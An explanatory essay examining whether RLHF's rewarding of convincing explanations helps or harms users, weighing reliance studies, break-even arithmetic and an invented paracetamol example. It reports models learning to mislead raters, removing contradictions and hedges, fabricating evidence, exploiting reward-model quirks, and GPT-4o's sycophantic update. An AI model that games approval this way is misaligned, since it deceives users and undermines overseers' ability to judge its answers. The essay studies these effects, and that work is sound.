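# Whether rewarding convincing explanations is harmless when AI models are usually right

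## How an explanation comes to be rewarded for being convincing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons along with their answers. Developers shape both partly by having people judge a model's outputs, then adjusting the model to produce more of what those people judged well. The judges often cannot verify everything they read, so a convincing explanation, meaning one that makes them more likely to accept an answer, tends to be rewarded whether or not the answer is right.

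How much this matters is debatable when a model is usually right. On one view, people reject a good deal of sound advice, and explanations that persuade them mostly lead them to right answers. On the opposing view, the same training removes the contradictions and hedges that help readers notice a wrong answer, so it does harm precisely when readers need a warning.

### From judgements to training

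The method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers start with a model that has only learned to continue text, then train it on examples of questions with good answers until it replies to a question instead of continuing the text.

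Developers then collect preferences. The model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater says which is better. The rater is a person or model whose judgement goes into training, not the user who later relies on the answer. Raters often mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a plain A or B before training, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one. The preferred output may still be wrong because, as Lambert points out, raters choose the better of the outputs they are shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong.

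From these choices the developers train a reward model, a language model that reads an output and returns a single number. The usual way to connect numbers with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, one of the statistical tools that a survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), relates to this kind of training. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

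$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A leads by one point, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no score marks the boundary between right and wrong.

Finally, the developers train the model to score highly on the reward model. The model responds to many prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because optimisation without this limit exploits flaws in the reward model.

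An approval reward scores an output by whether a rater, or a model imitating raters, approves of it. Developers can also use a correctness reward, which scores an output by whether the answer is right. That works where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding, and Lambert describes a fast-growing share of computing power going into it. But a correctness reward usually depends only on the final answer, not on the prose around it. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and the models still answered accurately.

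Commercial models are trained on a mixture of reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the company's signals whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The post explains why OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became noticeably eager to please. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. Developers choose how much weight to give user approval, and they can get it wrong.

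### Right, approved and paid for

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities that people conflate when they talk about "good answers". Correctness is what developers want, and establishing it can take several experts working without a time limit. Human approval is one person's judgment, usually made under time pressure, and that person may take shortcuts and miss subtle errors. The reward model's score is an automatic imitation of that judgment, which makes it practical to score every output in training.

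An invented example shows how a convincing explanation can be wrong. A woman with a cold has just taken two paracetamol tablets and asks a chatbot whether she may also drink a cold-and-flu sachet. Many sachets also contain paracetamol, so she should read the packet and wait if the drug is listed. The model drafts two outputs. Output A is that she can, because the tablets act on pain and the sachet acts on a blocked nose, so the two will not interfere with each other. Output B is that she probably shouldn't yet, because many sachets contain the same drug as the tablets, and that she should check the ingredients.

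A rater with a minute to spare and no training in pharmacy may well pick output A, because it is direct, offers a mechanism and doesn't contradict itself. Output B hedges and leaves the reader with something to do. But B is more correct, and a pharmacist would have chosen it at once.

The reward model learns from this comparison and many thousands of others, and it may pick up a general pattern, such as giving a confident reason a higher score than a hedge. It will then apply that pattern to questions about tax or tenancy that no rater saw. Its scores can also differ from the raters' own judgments. Lambert describes models that learned to repeat rare fragments of text because a quirk of the reward model gave them a high score, though no human reader would have.

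These gaps have been measured in one setting. Wen and colleagues noticed that the people judging their model's programs relied on a few simple test cases, so they built a reward for passing the two easiest tests. This reward missed most errors, but its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between judges. Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained models on signals of this sort, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that a judge labels correct) rose.

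Approval is still a useful signal. According to Lambert, over-optimisation usually means that pursuing a proxy first improves what developers care about and only later makes it worse. Much of the disagreement is about which of these stages a usually accurate model is in.

### Convincing, correct, checkable, faithful

The two answers about the sachet also help distinguish four properties of an explanation. A convincing explanation makes the reader more likely to accept the answer, which depends on how the text reads. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, treats plausibility as a quality of the explanation as a rationale, without implying that its claims match the picture. A correct explanation makes true claims that support the answer. Output A's claims are true, since tablets do relieve pain and sachets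 do relieve a blocked nose, but they don't support its answer because they concern symptoms and the danger comes from the ingredients.

A checkable explanation lets the reader test the answer with less effort than working it out alone. A reader with the packet can check Output B in ten seconds. Output A directs the reader to facts that are correct but doesn't show the real problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations can make people more likely to follow an AI system's wrong advice, but can make them less likely to do so when verifying the output is easy relative to solving the task.

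A faithful explanation reports the reasons that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that faithfulness and correctness are independent, since a model can get an answer wrong and still accurately describe the reasoning behind it. If the model did match remedies by symptom, Output A is a faithful report of a mistake. Conversely, *State over Tokens* describes reasoning text that lays out a valid path to the solution even though the model's computation took a different one.

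*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Someone who has read Output A should expect the model to approve any other pair of remedies sold for different symptoms. If the model does not approve such a pair, the reason it stated in Output A probably isn't what led to its answer.

Raters reward an explanation for being convincing almost by definition, and for being correct as far as they can recognise it. They reward checkability if they check. They hardly reward faithfulness, because they read the output and can't see the computation that produced it.

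### Counting what users accept

Whether this does harm depends on what users do with the answers. The basic measure is the acceptance rate, or how often users adopt the model's answer, and researchers need to calculate it separately for right and wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work on the misuse and disuse of automation. Researchers have studied underreliance less, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm.

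In an invented example, a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its users see either plain explanations or more convincing ones.

| | Plain explanations | More convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 27 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
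| Acceptance rate, right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Acceptance rate, wrong answers | 40% | 70% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 20 points |

Discernment is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) uses the word this way to describe people who relied on accurate predictions more often than on inaccurate ones. In the table, the convincing explanations cut underreliance by two thirds but leave users worse at telling good answers from bad. A single acceptance rate would hide this loss of discernment. The table is invented, but the pattern also occurs in practice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that some kinds of explanation pushed people towards accepting answers whether they were right or wrong.

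It is not a law, however. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people AI predictions on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When a language model's explanation accompanied the prediction, participants agreed with 89.2 per cent of the correct predictions, against 62.5 per cent when they saw the prediction alone. They also recovered from the AI's wrong predictions more often than the 27.5 per cent they managed without an explanation, yet they still failed to correct more than half of them. (Failing to correct an error is a little broader than accepting it, since a person can reject one wrong option and choose another.)

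An acceptance rate doesn't show whether an explanation persuaded users or they already agreed with the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 had people decide before seeing the advice, which lets researchers see who changed their minds.

Even if the counts in the table are exact, they aren't enough to tell which column is better, because the result also depends on fallback accuracy, which is how often users end up right when they reject the model's answer and decide or check for themselves. The convincing explanations lead users to accept 21 more answers, 18 right and 3 wrong. If fallback accuracy is one in three, users make 74 right decisions out of 100 with the plain explanations and 85 with the convincing ones. If users check every rejected answer against a source that is never wrong, they make 96 and 93.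 The columns tie when fallback accuracy is 18/21, or about 86%. This calculation assumes that users' own judgement is equally good on the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, which is probably too generous to users, since some questions are hard for everybody.

Rewarding a usually correct model for being convincing can lead users to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected, but also wrong answers they would otherwise have caught. The question is whether users end up better or worse off overall.

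Whether rewarding convincing explanations is harmless may depend on three things. Model accuracy, the share of answers that are right on a stated set of questions, determines how many wrong answers a good explanation could make convincing. How much the raters can check determines how often training rewards explanations that are convincing but wrong; ratings from a panel of pharmacists would have trained the reward model differently on the sachet. Errors also differ in how much harm they do, but the table counts them all equally. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a health worker who acts on a chatbot's incorrect answer and may give a patient the wrong dose. If she had instead distrusted a correct answer and been cautious, the patient would usually have been safe.

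## The case that it mainly helps people accept right answers

A model that is right nine times out of ten gives most of its explanations in support of right answers. If training makes all of its explanations more convincing, most of the added persuasion therefore favors right answers. Some readers would otherwise have rejected those answers and done worse on their own. The training can help more people than it harms, even if a more convincing explanation raises acceptance of a wrong answer more than of a right one.

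Output B in the sachet example was right, but it hedged, and a tired reader could skim it and drink the sachet anyway. A model that had learned to open with a blunt warning about taking the same drug twice would give the same advice, and more people would follow it. This view requires the model to be right more often than its readers would be, and the readers to be hesitant to accept its answers. It can hold even if readers aren't gullible and the explanations aren't faithful.

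### Who defends it

Few researchers defend this view outright. The closest thing to a published defence is about confidence scores rather than explanations. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave crowdworkers sets of 32 two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. In place of an AI's advice, the study used the average of earlier participants' answers. This advice was right about 80 per cent of the time, and participants knew how accurate it was.

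Participants moved their mark only about half the time, but some already agreed with the advice, so their final accuracy is better evidence that they relied on it too little. Across four tasks, accuracy rose from 64–73 per cent before the advice to 74–77 per cent after it. Copying the advice every time would have given them about 80 per cent.

The researchers then modelled how people respond to advice and used the model to choose how much confidence to display. If A is the AI's original confidence on a log-odds scale, positive for one option and negative for the other, the displayed figure was

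$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{sign}(A)(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, users see the AI's original confidence. A higher β raises the minimum, so at β = 1 users never see a confidence below 73 per cent for the recommended option, however unsure the AI was. The recommendation stays the same. Participants who saw the exaggerated figures ended up more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

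*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, a 2024 study, found that both overconfident and underconfident AI made people's decisions worse. Although the study as a whole counts against rewarding persuasion, its finding on underconfidence gives the practice some support. When the AI displayed less confidence than its accuracy justified, people ignored correct advice, so unnecessary hedging does harm too.

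Other researchers have stated the underlying logic without drawing conclusions about training. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when an AI is more accurate than an unaided person, the person can improve by always following it, and then asks why a person should be involved at all. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) examines how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It shows that this matters little if the person's accuracy is very low, because that person should follow the AI regardless.

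Developers who train on user preference mostly assume this view without stating it. A developer who rewards thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, need only claim that users mostly approve of answers that serve them well, not that persuasion is harmless. Some arithmetic supports the view. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors on two outputs are independent. A rater comparing the two will see two right answers 81 per cent of the time, one right and one wrong 18 per cent of the time, and two wrong answers 1 per cent of the time. In most comparisons, then, the rater can only teach the model how to present a right answer. Errors aren't really independent, since the model tends to get a hard question wrong both times, so pairs of wrong answers are more common than this. When the model is wrong, it will also use whatever presentation it has learned. The argument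 therefore depends on what happens when users read the answers.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the model's accuracy, and suppose users accept a share A₁ of its right answers and a share A₀ of its wrong ones. The earlier example with 100 questions used a single fallback accuracy, but people often do worse on questions the model gets wrong. So let f₁ be their fallback accuracy when the model is right and f₀ when it is wrong.

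If the model is right, users end up right either by accepting or by rejecting the answer and then reaching it another way. If the model is wrong, they end up right only by rejecting the answer and then finding the correct one. Their overall accuracy is

$$p\,[A_1 + (1 - A_1) f_1] + (1 - p)(1 - A_0) f_0$$

Now suppose more convincing explanations raise acceptance of right answers by a and acceptance of wrong answers by b. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new leaves

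$$\Delta = p \cdot a \cdot (1 - f_1) - (1 - p) \cdot b \cdot f_0$$

The factor (1 − f₁) is there because accepting a right answer helps only users who would otherwise have been wrong. Likewise, accepting a wrong answer harms only users who would otherwise have been right, which is why the second term contains f₀.

The table uses invented figures in which persuasion raises acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 5.

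| Model accuracy | Fallback accuracy when the model is right | Fallback accuracy when the model is wrong | Gain on right answers | Loss on wrong answers | Net change in users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 40% | 1.8 points | 0.6 points | +1.2 points |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points | −1.2 points |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 0.1 points | 1.4 points | −1.3 points |

Discernment falls by 10 points in every row, but users in the top row are better off. Evidence that convincing explanations lower discernment therefore doesn't refute the view by itself.

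Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

$$\frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{b \cdot f_0}{a \cdot (1 - f_1)}$$

With the fallback figures in the top two rows, the right-hand side is 3, so the more convincing explanations help if the model is right more than three times as often as it is wrong, which means more than 75 per cent of the time.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports measured shifts that can replace the invented ones. Participants answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Those who chatted with Claude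 got 82.4 per cent right when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one.

Those are changes in accuracy of +12.2 and −15.1 points, so they already include the fallback terms. If a model argued this well for every answer it gave, right or wrong, its users would break even when it was right about 55 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, they would gain about 9.5 points over working alone. In a follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3, the changes were +8.3 and −17.5 points, so the break-even accuracy was about 68 per cent.

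That compares persuasion with no help, but the question about training is whether more persuasive help is better than less persuasive help. The human persuaders are a rough stand-in for less persuasive help. Participants got 78.0 per cent right when a person argued for the right answer and 62.4 per cent when a person argued for the wrong one. Replacing the person with Claude added 4.4 points when the adviser argued for the right answer and took away 7.3 when it argued for the wrong one, so the more persuasive adviser helps on balance if advisers are right more than about 62 per cent of the time. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, participants would score about 3 points higher with the more persuasive adviser.

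The weak point in this calculation is that the persuaders argued for wrong answers about half the time, and participants knew that the advice might be wrong. People who knew that a model was right nine times in ten would probably be less guarded, and more of them would accept its errors. But if the gain stayed at 12.2 points, users would still do better with the model than alone as long as it was right more than about 85 per cent of the time, even if every wrong argument fooled every participant and the whole 70.2 per cent was lost.

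### Users who would have checked

The bottom row of the table has the same model and the same shifts in acceptance as the top row, but accuracy falls, because here unconvinced users check the answer and are nearly always right when they do. Persuading them to accept a right answer therefore gains almost nothing, while persuading them to accept a wrong one prevents a check that would nearly always have caught the error. With these fallback figures, the model would have to be right more than 99 per cent of the time for the more convincing explanations to improve accuracy.

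The remaining benefit is time saved. For every hundred questions, users in the bottom row accept 4.5 more right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones, so they do six fewer checks and make about 1.3 more mistakes. Saving nearly five checks for each extra mistake is well worthwhile when a check takes an hour and a mistake costs pennies, but far too risky when the answers are doses of medicine.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about fallback accuracy, which depends on the situation as well as the person. The woman with the cold is almost certain to be right if she has the packet in her hand, but much less likely to be if she threw it away. People who argue for persuasion tend to imagine a user who would otherwise guess, while critics tend to imagine one who would otherwise look up the answer.

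Checking can also be much less reliable than the bottom row assumes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial in which 1,298 people in the UK were asked what they would do in ten invented medical situations, on a scale from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A control group could use any source they liked, and most used a search engine or visited trusted websites, often the National Health Service's. Across all groups, people chose the right course of action about 43 per cent of the time, and the control group did no better than the people using language models. Looking up the answer was a poor safeguard on those questions, and there was plenty of room for a better adviser to help.

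### Do people turn down right answers?

The view also assumes that people fail to use some of the right answers models give them. The usual evidence for this underreliance is that researchers have often found that a model alone does better than a person working with it. This evidence is fairly crude, because people can fail to benefit from a model in several ways, and only some of them involve rejecting its answers.

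*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a much-cited trial. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent.

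The physicians may have seen the right answer and dismissed it, but the trial didn't test that. Goh and colleagues say the cause may instead be that the model's output depends heavily on how people phrase the request. The researchers had refined their prompt before running GPT-4 alone, while the physicians had to write theirs on the spot. A more convincing explanation would not help a physician whose prompt never drew out the right diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the proposed explanations, including the dismissal of right suggestions, remain hypotheses.

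The gap also does not appear in every study. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians from across the United States, those with access to GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients' care than those without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did not perform significantly better or worse than the AI alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction.

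The gains can be very large when people have little relevant knowledge of their own. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model identified the disease. None of the students without one did, so nobody in the control group had a correct answer that a model could have persuaded them to abandon.

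In their trial, Bean and colleagues could see more closely what goes wrong because they could read the chats. When they gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ the full text of each situation, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and did worse than the control group.

Part of that loss happened before there was any right answer to accept. People often left out important symptoms, and a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of the chats. The rest, roughly more than half, happened because many people left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though it had come up in their chat.

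This supports the view less strongly than it seems to, because the models also suggested many wrong conditions. They named 2.2 conditions per chat on average, and only 34 per cent were right. People ended up listing 1.3 conditions, of which 39 per cent were right, so they were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Making every suggestion more convincing would have strengthened about two wrong ones for each right one. A list of possibilities isn't the same as an answer, but the example shows that the formula should use the model's accuracy in real conversations, where users forget to mention things. That accuracy can be far below the model's test score. These models were from 2024, and later ones would do better on the test, but Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether the improvement would reach users.

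Explanations can help people accept right answers without such a drawback. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: little more than a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

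Radiologists who saw an explanation followed right diagnoses 91 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on whether it was correct, compared with 81 to 90 per cent for those who saw only the diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses about 30 per cent of the time with or without an explanation. In the formula, a was positive and b was close to zero, which strongly supports the view. Even so, the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

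Two things limit how much this supports rewarding persuasion. First, asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, so some of the gain came from better answers. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, although this also removed many of the cases where help could have made a difference. Second, nobody had trained GPT-4 specifically to convince radiologists, and its explanations may have worked because the radiologists could check them.

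*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows the gap over a much wider range of tasks. This meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expressed differences in standard deviations to make unlike tasks comparable. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The shortfall grew to 0.54 where the AI was stronger, but where the person was stronger, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46.

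Two experiments in that set, which used the same design on different tasks, show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, people who know little about a task will reject the AI's right and wrong answers more or less indiscriminately, and more persuasion would help them most.

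Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. The results were similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. This is a correlation across very different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways.

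One of those ways might be whether people found out if they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 study, reanalysed the papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the AI could achieve alone when participants got feedback on outcomes, and with worse results when they didn't. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. The woman who drinks the sachet, for example, will probably feel fine and conclude that the advice was good.

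People don't always rely on AI too little, either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, they got slightly more than a third right. The teams got 81.7 per cent, better than the roughly three quarters that someone could have scored by picking the best AI for each question with hindsight. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both AI responses. Most of the time, people recognised that they didn't know and switched to a right answer. Making those systems more persuasive would have won over few stubborn users, and might mainly have affected people who were right to begin with.

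### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

Persuasion is easiest to defend when the people being persuaded already believe something false. Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then had a chatbot answer their reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced belief by 22 per cent and that the reduction lasted. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without presenting counter-evidence. The facts therefore seem to have caused the change in belief, which is encouraging, though it doesn't establish that true claims are generally easier to argue for.

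Rani and colleagues built a similar chatbot with GPT-4o and web search, and tested it on news headlines with pictures, some real and some fabricated. In each of three sessions over a month, 67 people judged alone whether four items were real, discussed the same items with the chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81 per cent of conversations, and those who started out right kept their answer in almost 99 per cent.

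Before the study began, the researchers ran the system on 55 items and removed the six it misclassified. That was reasonable for studying how people learn, but it meant that people discussed only items the system had judged correctly. In the formula, model accuracy was close to 100 per cent and the loss term was almost zero. With the six items left in, the system would have been right about 89 per cent of the time, and the experiment does not show how many people it would have persuaded to believe a fabricated story.

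The improvement did not carry over to the new items, which people judged alone after talking to the chatbot. Their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They had become worse at spotting fabricated stories, while their accuracy on real ones hardly changed. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by less, and that drop could have been chance. They therefore seem to have recovered somewhat between sessions without learning anything lasting.

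Tiredness could explain some of this, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group without it, and more than a third of the original participants dropped out or failed attention checks. The conversations offer a hint about the cause, but it is only correlational. People tended to be better at spotting fabricated stories unaided if their chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse if it had given away the answer at the start.

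If the decline is real, the break-even formula is biased in favour of persuasion, because it treats fallback accuracy as fixed when repeated persuasion may lower it. Suppose, for the top row of the table, that a year of convincing explanations has cut users' fallback accuracy by 10 points, to 50 per cent when the model is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong. The calculated benefit of convincing explanations would then rise from 1.2 points to 1.8, because people who have become worse at judging for themselves have more to gain from being told.

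## The case that it removes the signs by which people notice errors

In the break-even formula, a more convincing explanation raises acceptance of wrong answers by some given amount. The opposing view is about what causes this increase. People often reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one because something in the explanation looks off, such as two sentences that contradict each other or a link to a page on another subject. Features that make a reader suspect the answer in this way are error cues. Raters dislike these cues, so training on raters' approval makes them rarer, and it can do so without making the answers any better.

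Raters can penalize only the flaws they notice, and users tend to notice the same ones. Training therefore removes the flaws that would have put users on their guard and leaves mostly errors that neither group can see.

Consider a cue that appears only alongside wrong answers. Deleting it wins no extra acceptance for right answers, so a is zero and the change in users' accuracy is

$$\Delta = -(1 - p) \cdot b \cdot f_0$$

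Greater model accuracy shrinks this loss but never turns it into a gain.

### What gives a wrong answer away

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Contradictions made people suspicious. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had changed its date for the debut of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. In seven of the 11 cases where someone answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong, the person had checked a source. Broken links and irrelevant pages lowered people's confidence.

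Hedges are the most obvious sign that an answer may be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. After a hedge such as "I'm not sure, maybe", people chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time. They relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time after emphatic wording, and also after a plain "The answer is". A model that stops hedging therefore sounds certain to readers, even without emphatic wording.

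Missing steps in an argument are much harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one moral scenario, with a picture and a text, along with a model's verdict and reasoning. They planted flaws in some of the reasoning and asked the workers whether it contained an error. Workers caught 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of missing steps. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there.

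Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which no flaws had been planted. Missing steps were the most common error, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations. Training that removed the flaws raters catch and left the ones they miss would produce this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that this happened, because models may also skip steps to be brief, and readers may find some of those steps too obvious to state.

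### How a wrong answer loses its cues

Output A, the wrong answer about the cold-and-flu sachet, reads smoothly, but suppose that an early draft did not. The draft says that the woman can probably have the sachet, though brands vary. It calls the two remedies unrelated because the tablets act on pain and the sachet on a blocked nose, but adds that most sachets contain paracetamol, the drug in her tablets. It links to a page about hay fever. A careful reader has four reasons to doubt it: a hedge, a contradiction, an irrelevant source, and a leap from "they treat different symptoms" to "they are safe together".

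Hedges are one sign that an answer may be wrong. If a model writes two drafts that differ only in the word "probably", and a hurried rater prefers the one without it, then after enough comparisons like this the model will rarely hedge.

The contradiction takes longer. A rater who spots it rightly marks the draft down. The model could remove it by changing the advice or by leaving out the sentence about paracetamol, and either draft would please the rater. But a model that usually gets this question wrong will produce many drafts that leave out the sentence and few that change the advice, so training mostly reinforces omitting the true sentence that could have warned her.

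Raters who open the link find a page about hay fever and mark the draft down. Drafts that link to a respectable page on treating colds do better, even though that page doesn't mention combining remedies. (In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, some raters described models that went further and fabricated evidence.) Finally, a draft that adds "so the two will not interfere with each other" hides the gap in its reasoning with something that sounds like a conclusion.

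The result is Output A with a link to a reputable source. Approval rose at every step, though the advice never changed. A reward based only on whether the advice was correct would have given every draft the same low score.

The example depends on the model having few correct drafts. If half its drafts had told the woman to wait, raters would often have noticed the contradiction and found the right advice, and rewarding their approval would have improved the answer as well as the prose. The argument therefore applies to questions a model consistently gets wrong, which are also the ones where users most need a warning.

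### What happens when cues are present

Kim and colleagues followed their first study with a preregistered experiment, publishing the design and planned analysis before collecting data. Each of 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from "Theta", which the researchers presented as a prototype AI system. They had prepared its responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Theta was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and weren't told whether their own answers were correct. The responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

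| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. For right answers without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 0.60, standard error 0.19). The rise in percentage points was smaller for wrong answers, but they report no significant difference between the two effects. Participants also became more confident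 in their own answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Sources, on the other hand, raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, a significant difference (interaction coefficient −0.83, standard error 0.27). The links were real and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's links. People opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases that offered them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole gap.

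The most important result for this argument is that people accepted a wrong answer 83.3 per cent of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers happened to contain one, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

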